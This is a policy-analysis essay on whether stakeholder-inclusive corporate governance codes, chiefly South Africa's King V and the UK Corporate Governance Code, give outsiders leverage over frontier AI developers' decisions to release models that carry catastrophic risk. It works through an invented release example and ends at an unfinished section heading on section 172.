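# Stakeholder-inclusive corporate governance codes and catastrophic-risk decisions at frontier AI developers

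## What the codes are and what leverage over an AI developer would mean

A corporate governance code is a set of principles and recommended practices for company boards. Modern codes descend from the Cadbury Report, which a British committee wrote in 1992 after a run of corporate scandals, and most countries with a stock exchange now have one. Much of their text covers routine matters, such as how many directors should be independent of management and who sets the chief executive's pay. Under some codes, boards should also take account of people who own no shares, including employees, customers, communities and society at large. King V, which the Institute of Directors in South Africa published in October 2025, goes furthest in this direction, while the UK Corporate Governance Code is more cautious. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, has two relevant texts. The G20/OECD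 Principles of Corporate Governance guide governments in writing their own rules, and the Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises set out what governments expect of companies.

Frontier AI developers are companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability. They have boards like other companies, and some of their decisions could contribute to a catastrophe. Much of the law written specifically for such decisions is new and limited, so the question is whether older forms of stakeholder governance give anyone outside the boardroom leverage over them.

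### Boards, duties and codes

Shareholders elect a company's directors, who together form the board. The board appoints and dismisses the chief executive, approves strategy and sets the company's risk appetite, meaning the amount and kind of risk the company is willing to take to pursue its objectives. Managers do nearly everything else. Most directors of large companies work part-time and depend on those managers for information about the company.

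A board may therefore have little direct involvement with any particular AI model. According to *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (2026), a conference presentation on how company law already governs AI, Microsoft's internal review of higher-risk deployments has handled more than 900 submissions. A council of senior people meets quarterly and reports through the chief executive to a committee of the board. The directors shape this system and see what reaches them through it, but they do not decide each case.

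Directors owe the company care in making decisions and loyalty, which means acting in good faith for the company rather than for themselves. Under the business judgment rule, judges in Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, rarely second-guess a decision that directors made honestly and on good information. The rule protects a board that releases a profitable AI model despite signs that it is dangerous, and also a board that holds the model back, provided the directors can connect their caution to the company's long-run interest.

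Delaware directors also have a duty of oversight, which requires a good-faith effort to monitor risks that are critical to the business. The leading modern case, *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), arose after three people died from listeria in ice cream and it emerged that the manufacturer's board had no system for hearing about food safety. The plaintiff was a shareholder suing over the company's losses, and the families of the dead had no part in the claim. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* describes the duty as one that "requires attention without specifying conclusions". A board that received regular reports on a model's help with biological weapons, discussed them seriously and then approved the release would probably have satisfied it.

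Statutes and judges create duties like these, and courts enforce them. A listing rule is a condition that a stock exchange or its regulator sets for having shares traded on that market. A company that breaks one risks public censure, sometimes a fine and, as a last resort, removal from the market. A code is usually neither a law nor a listing rule, but it gets force from a listing rule that requires companies to report against it. Under the "comply or explain" approach used in the UK and Hong Kong, a listed company follows the code's provisions or says publicly why it did not. King V uses "apply and explain", under which the principles apply to everyone, but a company that omits or changes a recommended practice must explain what it did.

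A British company can depart from a provision without breaching the listing rule, provided it discloses the departure and gives its reasons. If the reasons are poor, it is up to the shareholders to object.

### Whom a board serves

Behind the codes lies an old disagreement about whose interests directors should pursue, and three positions in it matter here.

Shareholder primacy is the view that directors should run the company for its shareholders' returns, within the law. On this view, contracts and regulation protect everyone else. The argument for it is mostly about accountability. Failure is easier to see when a board has one objective, because a board that can appeal to employees' interests one year and society's the next can justify almost any decision, including one that serves its own members. The argument against it is that the contracts and regulation may not exist. If an AI developer's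 model helps start an epidemic, the people it kills on another continent never had a contract with the developer, and may not have had a regulator to protect them either.

The UK follows enlightened shareholder value, which Parliament wrote into section 172 of the Companies Act 2006. Directors still serve the shareholders, but in doing so they must have regard to employees, communities, the environment and the long term. The usual justification is that treating employees and communities badly tends to hurt the company eventually.

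King V's stakeholder-inclusive approach has the board weigh the interests of all who affect or are affected by the organisation, in the organisation's long-term best interests. On one reading, outsiders' interests count in their own right, which clearly separates this approach from the other two. But the reference to the organisation's long-term best interests could also mean that those interests always take priority, in which case the board may end up close to enlightened shareholder value while consulting more people.

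For most board decisions, the three positions lead to the same answer. Cheating customers or maiming employees harms them and, eventually, the share price. The positions lead to different answers when a company can impose a loss on outsiders that is much larger than any it could suffer itself.

### The decisions and the four tests

A catastrophic-risk decision is a decision to train, use internally, release, delay or withdraw a model that could contribute to mass death or comparable damage. Training and internal use carry risks too, although release gets the most attention. Thieves can steal an unreleased model, and a company can lose control of a model it uses only in its own research.

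Commercial pressure on such decisions is easy to find. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit filed in August 2025 over harm to a ChatGPT user, the plaintiffs allege that the company overrode its safety team's request for more time for red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) to beat a competitor's launch. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* treats the alleged decision as the kind of warning sign that the duty of oversight covers. The alleged harm was to individuals and not catastrophic, but decisions about catastrophic risk can involve the same choice between more testing and an earlier launch.

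Leverage means the power to change an AI developer's decision about catastrophic risk. Four tests help show whether a code, or a statute with similar aims, provides that power.

Reach is whether the rule binds the company. That normally depends on where the company is incorporated and where its shares trade, and founders have a good deal of choice over both. For example, Elon Musk's xAI was a Nevada public benefit corporation for about a year, from 2023 to 2024, so its directors had to balance shareholders' returns against other people's interests and a stated public benefit. It then became an ordinary corporation.

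Content is whether the rule bears on the decision. A provision on consulting the workforce may bind a developer without addressing how much help its models should give with a pathogen. Wording also matters, because a board required only to "consider" an interest can do so briefly and then override it.

Standing determines who can invoke a rule. Under ordinary company law that is mainly shareholders, who tend to sue over money and control. Law360's *Meta Investors Say No-Vote Stock Plan Benefits Zuckerberg* reports that in October 2026 union pension funds and other investors sued Mark Zuckerberg and Meta's directors in Delaware over a share plan that, they argue, would let Zuckerberg sell billions of dollars of stock while cementing his voting control. Companies can also restrict how shareholders sue. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, steers shareholder disputes to a Texas business court and to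 arbitration, and prohibits investor class actions. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* expect opponents to challenge this arrangement.

There is one exception. Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and because OpenAI began as a nonprofit with a mission to benefit everyone, its beneficiaries are "all of humanity" (Delaware News, 2025). A public official can therefore act for people who own nothing in the company, though those people cannot compel the official to do so.

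Consequence is what follows a breach. It can be as mild as an awkward paragraph in the annual report or as strong as a court order that stops a release. Timing matters a lot, because damages awarded three years after a release cannot undo it and work only if the prospect of paying them deterred the board beforehand.

A rule that fails any one of these tests gives outsiders little leverage. It could still have some influence, because directors who already want to hold a model back may be able to cite a code to angry investors as evidence that a respectable board is supposed to think about the public. This counts in the codes' favour, but it does nothing to restrain directors who are not already cautious.

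### Which developers the rules reach

Two leading American developers went public in 2026. SpaceX began trading on Nasdaq in June with a record $75 billion offering (Tech Times, *SpaceX IPO Opens at $135 on Nasdaq*, 2026). Anthropic broke that record in November by raising $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026).

OpenAI remains private. In a September interview, its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a 2026 listing, calling it "an ill-advised moment to go public" given the public alarm over AI safety (Garfinkle, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, 2026). By 1 December the listing was expected in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026). The business is a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation (OpenAI,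 *Built to benefit everyone*), and both are incorporated in Delaware (The Fletcher School, *Does AI serve society or shareholders*).

The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Developer | Incorporated in | Shares trade on | Stakeholder code or statute that binds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Delaware | Nasdaq | Delaware's public benefit corporation law |
| OpenAI | Delaware | Unlisted | Delaware's public benefit corporation law |
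| Alphabet (Google DeepMind) | Delaware | Nasdaq | None for the parent; section 172 for its UK subsidiary |
| Meta | Delaware | Nasdaq | None |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Texas | Nasdaq | None |
| Tencent | Cayman Islands | Hong Kong | Hong Kong's governance code |
| Zhipu | Mainland China | Hong Kong | Hong Kong's governance code; Article 20 of China's Company Law, on employees, consumers and the public interest |
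| MiniMax | Cayman Islands | Hong Kong | Hong Kong's governance code |

None of the eight is listed in Johannesburg or London, so no listing rule requires them to report against King V or the UK Code. The OECD Guidelines cover multinationals operating in or from adhering countries, including the United States, but they are recommendations, so they are not in the table. Anything in the last column for an American developer is a statute. Of the developers here, only the three in Hong Kong must report against a corporate governance code with stakeholder provisions.

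Nasdaq has its own governance rules, mostly about matters such as independent directors. It relaxes several of them for a "controlled company", in which a single holder or group has more than half the votes for directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) both disclose that status, and SpaceX's also states that the company intends to use the exemptions.

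### The release example

An invented case shows how the three positions differ. A developer has finished a new model, and tests suggest that it gives real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The safeguards catch most requests for such help, but not all. A rival is weeks ahead, so the developer will lose customers if it waits.

Release would earn the company $10 billion but add a 1-in-1,000 chance of a catastrophe that does $20 trillion of harm to other people. The catastrophe would also wipe out the company's entire value of $1 trillion. Multiplying each loss by its probability gives an expected loss of $1 billion for the company and $20 billion for everybody else.

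| $ billion | Counting only the company's interest | Counting harm to others in full |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings from release | +10 | +10 |
| Company's expected loss | −1 | −1 |
| Expected harm to others | not counted | −20 |
| Result | +9 | −11 |
| Decision | Release | Do not release |

The numbers are illustrative and not based on estimates for any real model. The company's value is at least of the right order of magnitude, since EconoTimes reported that OpenAI was seeking money at a target valuation of $1.25 trillion in December 2026. The $20 trillion crudely combines mass death and economic ruin in one figure, and many people would refuse to put a monetary value on lives at all. The calculation also assumes that a board should be indifferent between a certain loss of $1 billion and a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $1 trillion.

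The decision depends on whose losses the board counts whenever releasing the model would add between a 1 in 2,100 and a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe. A company that counts only its own losses would release the model at any added chance up to 1 in 100, where its expected loss equals the $10 billion. If it also counted harm to others in full, the limit would be 1 in 2,100.

Taking a longer view does not close this gap. An enlightened board would consider lawsuits, new regulation, lost trust and the departure of its best researchers, but through all of these the company can lose at most its own value of $1 trillion. Because of limited liability, shareholders do not owe the other $19 trillion or more, so the people who were harmed bear that loss.

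Many shareholders own a slice of the whole economy. Index funds tracking $5.79 trillion of assets had to buy SpaceX stock within ten trading days of its listing, according to Tech Times. The savers behind such funds would be in danger themselves in a catastrophe, and would also bear part of the losses through their other holdings. A board that served all its shareholders' interests, including their safety and other investments, might therefore decline to release a model that risked catastrophe. But directors owe their duty to the company rather than to its investors' other assets, and at a company like SpaceX the founder's votes outweigh the index funds'.

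The 1-in-1,000 figure is the risk that this release adds to whatever risk the rival's model would bring anyway. A board that wants to release has an incentive to underestimate this added risk. If it persuades itself that a little over half of the danger would exist regardless, even a full count of the harm to outsiders would favour release. The rival's board can reason in the same way. A code that made directors care about outsiders would not remove this incentive, but it would give them a reason to check the estimate.

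Advice to boards on AI tends to stay in the first column. *Boards Need to Step Up on AI*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by Robert Maciejko and three co-authors, draws on the UK Code and the G20/OECD Principles to advise directors on AI. It compares the task to managing credit risk in banking, where a good bank prices the risk and holds reserves instead of refusing every loan. This is sensible for companies that use AI, which are the post's main audience. The comparison fails for the release example because a bank bears the losses on its own bad loans, and the company releasing a model would not bear all the losses itself.

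Disclosure to investors has a similar slant. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the filing says little about the risks to everyone else and proposes a second prospectus for the public. The imbalance is unsurprising, since a prospectus exists to inform people who might buy the shares, but it shows that standard disclosure focuses on risks to investors.

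The effect of any code therefore depends on whether stakeholders count for their own sake or only as a risk to the company. The board doesn't have to give outsiders full weight. In the release example, it holds the model back if it counts each dollar of harm to them at more than 45 cents. If it counts that harm only through what it would cost the company, the $1 billion already includes that cost, and the board releases the model.

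## South Africa's King V Code applied to a model release

No frontier AI developer has to follow King V, but it is the natural code to start with because it is the most stakeholder-minded. If it would not change the decision in the release example, the other codes are unlikely to. Whether it would change the decision depends on how its 13 principles and 150 recommended practices would apply to a board with a dangerous model and a rival weeks ahead.

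### From King I to King V

The reports are named after Mervyn King, a former judge. In Devineni's *The Code for a Rainbow Nation*, King recalls that the Institute of Directors and Nelson Mandela approached him in 1992 to form a committee and draft a code suited to a country about to become a democracy after decades of unequal opportunity under apartheid.

The King Committee's first report, published in 1994, already treated accountability to stakeholders as part of governance, according to the timeline in the *Sustainability Snapshot* (2026) from the South African Institute of Chartered Accountants (SAICA). King II (2002) added reporting on social and environmental performance alongside profit, and King III (2009) added the integrated report, which combines a company's financial and other results. *The evolution of the stakeholder-inclusive approach in the King Reports* compared the first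 four reports and found stakeholder inclusivity in all of them.

The disclosure rule changed more than the philosophy did between King III and King IV (2016). King III had 75 principles, and a company could decline to apply one if it explained why. King IV had 17 and assumed that every company applied all of them. A commentary in Board Agenda (2019) called for a return to the old rule, arguing that the new principles were "bland statements with which nobody can quarrel". The complaint is fair. No company will announce that its board does not lead ethically, so requiring companies to apply that principle places no burden on them.

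King V came out on 31 October 2025 and took effect for financial years starting on or after 1 January 2026. Most companies will publish their first full report under it in 2027, so it has almost no track record yet.

### How the Code works

IoDSA's *King V Code on Corporate Governance for South Africa* (2025) puts four "governance outcomes" first: ethical culture, performance and value creation, conformance and prudent control, and legitimacy. These outcomes are the final test of a board's work, so a board that carries out the recommended practices without achieving them cannot claim good governance.

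Each of the 13 principles is a one-sentence objective for one area of a board's work, such as strategy, risk, technology, pay or stakeholders. The practices are the concrete steps that support each principle. The Institute does not intend them as rules, and an organisation may scale them to its size, complexity, ownership and expected effect on society. That last factor matters for AI developers because some have few employees relative to their value, and the possible harm from their products would justify much heavier governance than headcount alone would. *King V is not a rulebook*, by the South African law firm ENS, defends this flexibility and complains that stakeholders are pressing companies to adopt identical practices whether or not they make sense.

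King V's main innovation is a standard form, IoDSA's *King V Disclosure Framework* (2025), which any organisation that claims to apply the code must complete and publish. For each principle, the board declares that it has implemented all the supporting practices except those it lists, and explains each exception and what it did instead. The board also gives its opinion on whether the organisation achieved the four outcomes.

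Under King IV, readers often could not tell which practices a company had skipped. Parmi Natesan, the Institute's chief executive, told IT-Online that the form would make it "easier to hold organisations accountable after things have gone wrong". Accountability after the fact is valuable for most governance failures, but much less so for one that kills a large number of people.

### The release example, practice by practice

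Suppose the developer in the release example were listed in Johannesburg and had adopted King V in full. Its board must decide whether to release the model, which would earn the company $10 billion but add a 1-in-1,000 chance of a catastrophe that would do $20 trillion of harm to others.

Practice 1(e) is the closest the Code comes to counting that harm in full. It makes fairness one of the characteristics directors should show, and fairness includes taking responsibility for the organisation's "actual and reasonably expected" impact on the environment, society and future generations. The impact need not also hurt the company. A director could therefore raise the $20 billion of expected harm with the board, and under the Code a colleague would be wrong to object that it was none of the company's business. But the practice sets no limit on the harm a board may accept, so a board could "take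 responsibility" for a risk by discussing it seriously and then going ahead.

Under practice 20(c), the board appraises a proposed strategy for the negative impacts that the board can reasonably expect, and for ways to avoid or mitigate them. Launching one model may not count as a strategy, but a plan to build ever more capable models and race rivals to market certainly does. The board would have approved that plan long before the test results arrived, and the practice may be most useful at that point. With no finished product waiting and no customers about to leave, the board can decide in advance which result in a biological-weapons test would stop a launch.

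The phrase "reasonably expected" makes both practices hard to apply. People do not ordinarily expect an event with a 1-in-1,000 chance, so a company lawyer could advise that the text does not cover the epidemic. The better view is that the board can expect an increase in danger, even if it does not expect an epidemic, because it has evidence that the model helps with weapons. South African courts take a similar approach in negligence cases, where since *Kruger v Coetzee* (1966) they have asked whether a reasonable person would have foreseen the reasonable possibility of harm and taken steps against it. However, King V's drafters chose "expected", which is narrower than "possibility", and a board that wanted to release the model could rely on that choice.

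Practice 93 covers risk management, including unlikely events. Under it, the board should determine the nature and extent of the risks the organisation is willing to take in pursuit of its objectives, and ensure that its actual exposure stays within those limits. Whether the release can proceed depends on how the board expresses its risk appetite, because two limits that both satisfy the practice can lead to opposite decisions. If the limit is a 1-in-500 chance per year of losing the company, the release uses up half of it and can proceed. The same model exceeds the limit tenfold if the board instead allows a 1-in-10,000 added chance of mass death from any one release.

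A limit of the second kind would still have some effect, because managers who wanted to launch would have to ask the directors to raise it, and the minutes would show who agreed. However, the practice does not require a board to adopt such a limit, and its wording is aimed more at risks that arise from the organisation's surroundings and threaten its plans. According to Werksmans' *King V* (2025), a law firm's guide, the new edition also shifts the principle on risk slightly towards taking opportunities.

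#### Artificial intelligence

Practice 109 applies to the development, use and distribution of emerging technologies, so it covers training, internal use and release. For AI, 109(c) lists values that include security, privacy, explainability and trustworthiness, but not safety. It also calls for clear accountability for decisions and outcomes, with human oversight and override mechanisms that match the level of risk "to the organisation and its stakeholders".

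Because of those last three words, how strong the controls must be depends partly on the danger to other people, whether or not that danger is "reasonably expected". A board facing a possible $20 trillion of harm would need far stronger controls than one whose chatbot might give a customer the wrong refund.

The board would have to ask who can shut the model down, how quickly, what signs of misuse would trigger that decision, and how the company is releasing the model. If customers reach it through the company's own servers, staff can watch for misuse and withdraw it. If the company publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), anyone can keep a copy, and the company can no longer override it. On a fair reading of 109(c), a board could hardly publish the weights of a model this dangerous.

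Human oversight suits the main danger in the example, a biological weapon, less well than it suits software that makes decisions by itself, such as approving loans, where a person can step in and reverse a mistake. The harm from a biological weapon comes from someone's deliberate act, and the company may learn of it only when people fall ill. An override would stop the model from giving further help but could not recall the instructions it had already given. A board could have excellent override mechanisms and still release the model in the example, whose safeguards miss some requests.

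#### Pay, assurance and stakeholders

The Code's provisions on pay come closest to addressing the commercial pressure behind an early launch. Under practices 113 and 114, a pay policy should support objectives within the company's risk appetite, use performance measures that minimise negative impacts, and list events that would make executives lose their awards, including awards already received.

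Clawback would do little here. If an executive stands to receive $50 million in shares for launching the model on time, and the chance of a catastrophe is one in a thousand, a rule that cancels the award after a catastrophe has an expected cost to her of $50,000. The catastrophe would make the shares worthless anyway. Performance measures are more promising because they take effect before the launch. The board could tie part of the bonus to finishing the safety tests and none of it to the launch date.

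The board also needs to know whether the 1-in-1,000 figure is reliable, given the incentive to underestimate it. Practice 122 offers a partial remedy called combined assurance, in which managers, risk specialists, auditors and outside experts together check all the significant risks. The outside experts may include "safety and process assessors", which fits a firm that tests whether a model's safeguards hold. Under practice 131, internal audit should have enough skill and money for the organisation's risks, have access to such specialists, and give an annual opinion on governance, risk management and control. Its head works independently of management and reports to the chair of the audit committee.

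Researchers have proposed internal audit for AI developers. In the release example, an auditor who did not build the safeguards could examine how often they fail and how the company arrived at its estimate. But an audit plan follows a yearly cycle, and the Code does not require the company to wait for the auditors before a launch.

Under Practice 135, the board should ensure that the company identifies groups that its activities could significantly affect, directly or indirectly, even if those groups have no influence over the company. These would include people on another continent who have never used the model. But under 135(b), the company then analyses the "risks and opportunities to the organisation" that arise from those groups' interests. This step leaves the $20 billion out of the calculation, so the board again counts only the company's own expected loss.

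#### What outsiders would learn

A conscientious board would produce a good deal of evidence by working through these practices. Little of it would have to become public.

| Practice | What the board would record | What it would have to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| 20(c), strategy | Harms it expects and the test result that would stop a launch | A high-level description of purpose, strategy and business model |
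| 93, risk | Its limit on the added chance of catastrophe | Whether it is satisfied that risk management and controls are effective |
| 109(c), AI | Who can withdraw the model, and how fast | Whether it is satisfied that accountability is clear and that human oversight matches the risk |
| 113 and 114, pay | How far bonuses depend on launching | Performance measures, targets and their relative weights |
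| 122 and 131, assurance | Who checked the safeguards and the 1-in-1,000 estimate | Whether the audit committee is satisfied with assurance and internal audit |
| 135, stakeholders | Which groups a catastrophe would harm | Whether it is satisfied with how the company manages stakeholder relationships |

For risk, compliance and technology, every specific item on the form concerns whether the board "is satisfied". A board that had released the model could truthfully answer yes to each. An outsider could learn much more from the items on pay, such as that revenue counted for 60% of a bonus and safety for 5%, although the company may wait until after the period ends to disclose targets it considers commercially sensitive.

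Practice 26(b) could lead to more disclosure. Under it, companies should report significant effects on stakeholders and society as well as matters that affect their finances, an approach known as double materiality. Forvis Mazars' *King V Code* quotes a similar statement from the companion document on the Code's concepts. If "reasonably expected" is read generously, the developer would have to tell the public about the danger from its model. The disclosure would probably still come late, because a company whose financial year matches the calendar year could release the model in February and report on it more than a year later.

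### Whose interests come first

Under principle 13, the board takes a stakeholder-inclusive approach "in the long-term best interests of the organisation". The Code does not settle which interests take priority when the organisation's conflict with its stakeholders', so directors on either side could cite the principle.

A director who wanted to hold the model back would start with practice 1(e), which does not mention the company's interests. She could add that practice 26 separates effects on the company's finances from effects on other people, which shows that the drafters knew the difference and cared about both. The list of outcomes also supports her, because the Institute would not have needed legitimacy as a separate outcome if stakeholders mattered only for their effect on the company's performance. The companion text that Werksmans quotes contrasts the King approach with "the primacy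 of the interests of the providers of financial capital". The Code also describes the company as "a nexus for the interests of a variety of stakeholders", which is hard to reconcile with treating those people purely as a source of risk.

More of the text would support her opponent. Practice 1(a) defines integrity partly as acting in the best interests of the organisation, which comes up again under responsibility. The principles on risk and technology are both meant to help the organisation pursue its strategy and objectives. He could argue that legitimacy is something the organisation has or loses, much like a reputation, and that 135(b) confirms this view of stakeholders.

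In an earlier draft of IoDSA's *King V Code* (2025), organisations were to create value "not only for themselves". The matching passage in the final Code starts from the premise that an organisation's long-term success relies on healthy social and ecological systems. Both versions support creating value for society, but the final one gives a self-interested reason for it.

His reading is better when the two sets of interests truly conflict. The organisation's best interests are the closest thing the Code has to a rule for resolving such conflicts, and that standard matches the law. Section 76 of South Africa's Companies Act of 2008 requires directors to act in the best interests of the company, and a voluntary code cannot change that requirement.

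This does not necessarily mean release. "The organisation" is not the same as its share price, and a board that thinks of it as an institution meant to last for generations may be very unwilling to risk its existence. In the release example, the board would decline on the company's interests alone if it treated the 1-in-1,000 chance of ruin as more than ten times worse than the $1 billion expected loss. Some boards would be that cautious, though many would not, and King V would support their decision without requiring other boards to do the same.

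### What gives King its force

King V's force comes from the stock exchange, a statutory committee and the courts. The code does not by itself bind directors, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Introduction and Objectives* points out.

The listing requirements of the Johannesburg Stock Exchange (JSE) bind companies and their directors. A listed company must disclose how it has complied with the whole of King V, but Kleitman (2026) explains in *King V* that only certain parts are mandatory. In Kleitman's comparison, these include parts on director independence, who may chair the board, who sits on its committees and the position of the company secretary. Michalsons, a technology law firm, found the same pattern under earlier editions, when none of the principles on governing information technology was compulsory. A listed developer would therefore have to report on practice 109 but could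 depart from it by explaining why. In August 2026 the Financial Sector Conduct Authority (FSCA) invited objections to its *Proposed Amendments to the JSE Listings Requirements* (2026), which cover corporate governance.

South African company law has created something closer to a safety institution, the social and ethics committee. Listed companies must have one, as must other companies above a certain "public interest score", a points total based on workforce, turnover, debts and number of owners. Regulations under the Companies Act require the committee to monitor the company's effect on public health and safety, including the effect of its products. The committee raises concerns with the board and reports to shareholders at the annual meeting. Under King V, most of its members should also be non-executives, with at least one of them independent.

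In the release example, the biological-weapons results would belong on this committee's agenda, and few companies elsewhere have a body with a legal duty to examine them. But the committee can only advise on a launch, not veto it. The public has no seat on the committee, and it reports annually to the shareholders, who gain from the release.

#### King in court

According to Webber Wentzel's *King V launched in South Africa*, South African courts treat King's principles as part of generally accepted governance practice when deciding what standard to expect of directors. The courts have been inconsistent in their approach to unlisted private companies, as Werksmans concedes. Lawyers often cite three judgments as evidence of King's influence, but none closely resembles the release example.

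The strongest example of a court using King against directors is *Minister of Water Affairs and Forestry v Stilfontein Gold Mining Company* (2006). The government had ordered mining companies to keep pumping water out of connected gold mines to stop it flooding neighbouring shafts and polluting the area. Stilfontein's directors resigned together, leaving nobody to carry out the company's obligations. Judge Hussain, who heard the minister's contempt application, described King's recommendations as widely accepted in South African business and found the mass resignation contrary to them. King helped show how far the directors had fallen short by walking away from a danger to outsiders, but the government's leverage came from water law and a court order.

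*SABC v Mpofu* began when the board of South Africa's state broadcaster suspended its chief executive, Dali Mpofu. He sought urgent declaratory orders in *Mpofu v South African Broadcasting Corporation Ltd and Others* (Tsoka, 2008). On appeal in 2009, a full bench held that the suspension was invalid because the board had not properly convened the meeting where it made the decision. The judges drew on King for the standard of conduct they expected of a board. The case, which concerned an executive's job, supports the idea that a board must follow a fair process.

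In *Mthimunye-Bakoro v PetroSA* (2015), a director of the state oil company fought her colleagues' attempt to remove her. The court held that she had a personal financial interest in the question and so could not take part in the board's vote. The decision rested on the Companies Act's rule about conflicts of interest, though lawyers cite the case in discussions of King and directors' duties.

In the three cases, courts used King to help assess whether directors had behaved as directors should. No judge stopped a company from making a profitable decision because it would harm stakeholders.

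### King V on the four tests

King V does not reach any frontier developer, because none is listed in Johannesburg. Naspers, a South African company that is listed there, holds a large indirect stake in Tencent, but its directors' duties under King concern Naspers. If an American developer set up a South African subsidiary large enough to need a social and ethics committee, the parent's board in the United States would still decide whether to release a model. Any developer could adopt the Code voluntarily, since the Institute wrote the principles for organisations of every kind, but this would mainly appeal to boards that were already cautious.

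King V does best on content. Practices 1(e), 20(c) and 109(c) would bring the harm to outsiders to the board's attention, and 109(c) would make publishing the weights of a dangerous model very hard to defend. But a board could follow all three and still decide to release the model through the company's own servers.

King V gives nobody standing to sue, but South African company law grants standing more widely than most. Trade unions can bring some kinds of case against directors, and a court can allow someone to act in the public interest. AfricanLII's *Directors beware! Court declares Dudu Myeni (former SAA chair) delinquent director* (2020) describes how two non-shareholders, the civil-society group Organisation Undoing Tax Abuse and a pilots' association, used these rules to sue Dudu Myeni, who had chaired the state airline. The court barred Myeni from directorships for life.

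That precedent would give some encouragement to anyone worried about an AI developer in South Africa. But the misconduct had damaged the airline, and the grounds for such an order centre on gross negligence, wilful misconduct and harm to the company. An order would be much harder to obtain against a board that had carefully weighed a profitable release. The plaintiffs also sued in 2017 and won in 2020, which is far too slow to influence a launch decision.

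Most of the other consequences also come late. The JSE can publicly censure a company that breaches its requirements or suspend trading in its shares, and Werksmans adds that directors who neglect King may face liability where poor governance leads to loss. Fines have been small by the standards of large companies. In 2020 the exchange fined Steinhoff R13.5 million, or less than $1 million, after the retailer had overstated its profits by billions of euros. King also did not prevent serious harm at Tiger Brands, a Johannesburg-listed food company. Health officials identified its factory as the source of a deadly listeria outbreak.

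A shareholder, a director or a trade union representing the company's employees could in principle block a release under section 20 of the Companies Act, which lets them ask the High Court to restrain a company from doing something inconsistent with the Act. Showing that the company had departed from King V would not be enough. The applicant would have to persuade a judge, within weeks, that the directors were breaching their statutory duty to the company. A board whose minutes showed that it had worked through practices 20, 93 and 109 before choosing to release the model would have a good defence.

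## The UK Corporate Governance Code and the failed claim against Shell's directors

In 2023 ClientEarth, an environmental charity with 27 shares in Shell, asked the High Court in England for permission to sue the oil company's directors over their handling of climate change. The case raises questions similar to those a court would face if asked to stop a company releasing a dangerous AI model, which no South African court has been asked to do. ClientEarth relied on the Companies Act 2006, which sets out in section 172 the duty directors owe when they make a decision. It did not rely on the UK Corporate Governance Code, a reporting standard that shapes what a listed company tells its shareholders but gives nobody a legal claim.

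### What a London-listed board reports

The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which oversees auditors and company reporting in Britain, writes the Code. Its *UK Corporate Governance Code 2024* (2024) has 18 principles and 41 provisions. Under Principle A, the board's role is to promote the company's long-term sustainable success, "generating value for shareholders and contributing to wider society". But the same product can both contribute to society and endanger it. The board in the release example could fairly say that its model speeds up medical research, and nothing in the principle requires it to subtract the $20 billion of expected harm. King V is stronger on this point because its practice on fairness covers a company's impact on society, good or bad.

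Under Provision 5, the board should understand the views of its "key stakeholders" and describe in the annual report how it considered them and the matters in section 172. The board decides who those stakeholders are, and it is unlikely to include people on another continent who have never dealt with the company. The provision is more specific about the workforce, for which the board should appoint a director from the workforce, set up a workforce advisory panel or make a non-executive director responsible for engaging with staff. If it does none of these, it should explain its alternative.

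At an AI developer, the workforce includes the researchers who ran the weapons tests. According to the FRC, it can also include contractors, which might cover outside testers. Under Provision 6, the workforce should be able to raise concerns in confidence, and the board should review their reports and arrange independent investigations. Under Provision 8, the minutes should record any director's unresolved concerns about how the company is run. These provisions may do more for safety than the phrase about wider society, since they let people who know about a danger warn the directors before a launch.

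The Code's provisions on risk focus on risks to the company. Under Principle O, the board decides the nature and extent of the principal risks the company will take to achieve its objectives, much as under King V. Under Provision 28, the board assesses the company's principal and emerging risks, describes the principal ones in the annual report and explains how it manages them. A footnote defines principal risks mainly as those that might threaten the company's business model, performance, solvency or reputation. A 1-in-1,000 chance of wiping out a $1 trillion company would probably qualify, so the annual report would tell shareholders something about it. The footnote allows for other kinds of risk, but a board that left out the harm to outsiders would still have followed the provision.

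#### The declaration on controls

Provision 29 is the main change in the 2024 edition, and it applies to financial years starting on or after 1 January 2026. The board must declare whether its material controls were effective on the balance sheet date, describe any that were not, and say what it is doing about them. In the FRC's 2023 review, 84 of 100 companies reported that they had reviewed their controls, but only 27 covered all the material ones. The FRC (2025) found that more than half the companies in a later sample mentioned the new provision, and that many gave details of their preparations.

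Each board decides which of its controls are material. In the release example, these should include the safeguards that block requests for help with weapons, because their failure could destroy the company. The declaration would still reveal little about the launch. Suppose the company released the model in February, found in April that the safeguards were failing and repaired them by November. Its annual report could truthfully declare that they were effective on 31 December. The board also decides what "effective" means, so safeguards designed to stop only 95% of dangerous requests could qualify. The Code does not require an outside expert to check the declaration.

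#### Who must report, and to whom

Companies with shares in the "commercial companies" category of the London listing regime must report against the Code, wherever they are incorporated, and so must closed-ended investment funds. An American developer that chose a secondary listing in London would not have to. Separate regulations require large private companies to disclose their governance arrangements, which they can do using a shorter set of principles.

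The FRC reviews the reports of about 100 companies a year and publishes its findings. In the 2025 review, 25 of the companies had departed from a provision, according to GRC Report's *Financial Reporting Council Review Points to More Transparent UK Governance Reporting* (2025). The FRC can criticise a poor explanation, but it cannot order a company to follow a provision or punish directors for a reckless product launch. A separate regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, enforces the listing rules and can censure or fine a company that omits the required statement.

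These powers are not about to grow. In January 2026, ministers dropped a planned bill that would have let a new regulator sanction directors for serious failures in financial reporting and audit, and chose to simplify company reports instead (Simmons & Simmons, *UK Corporate Governance Update Spring 2026*, 2026). Even that bill would not have given the regulator a say over what a company sells.

### What section 172 requires

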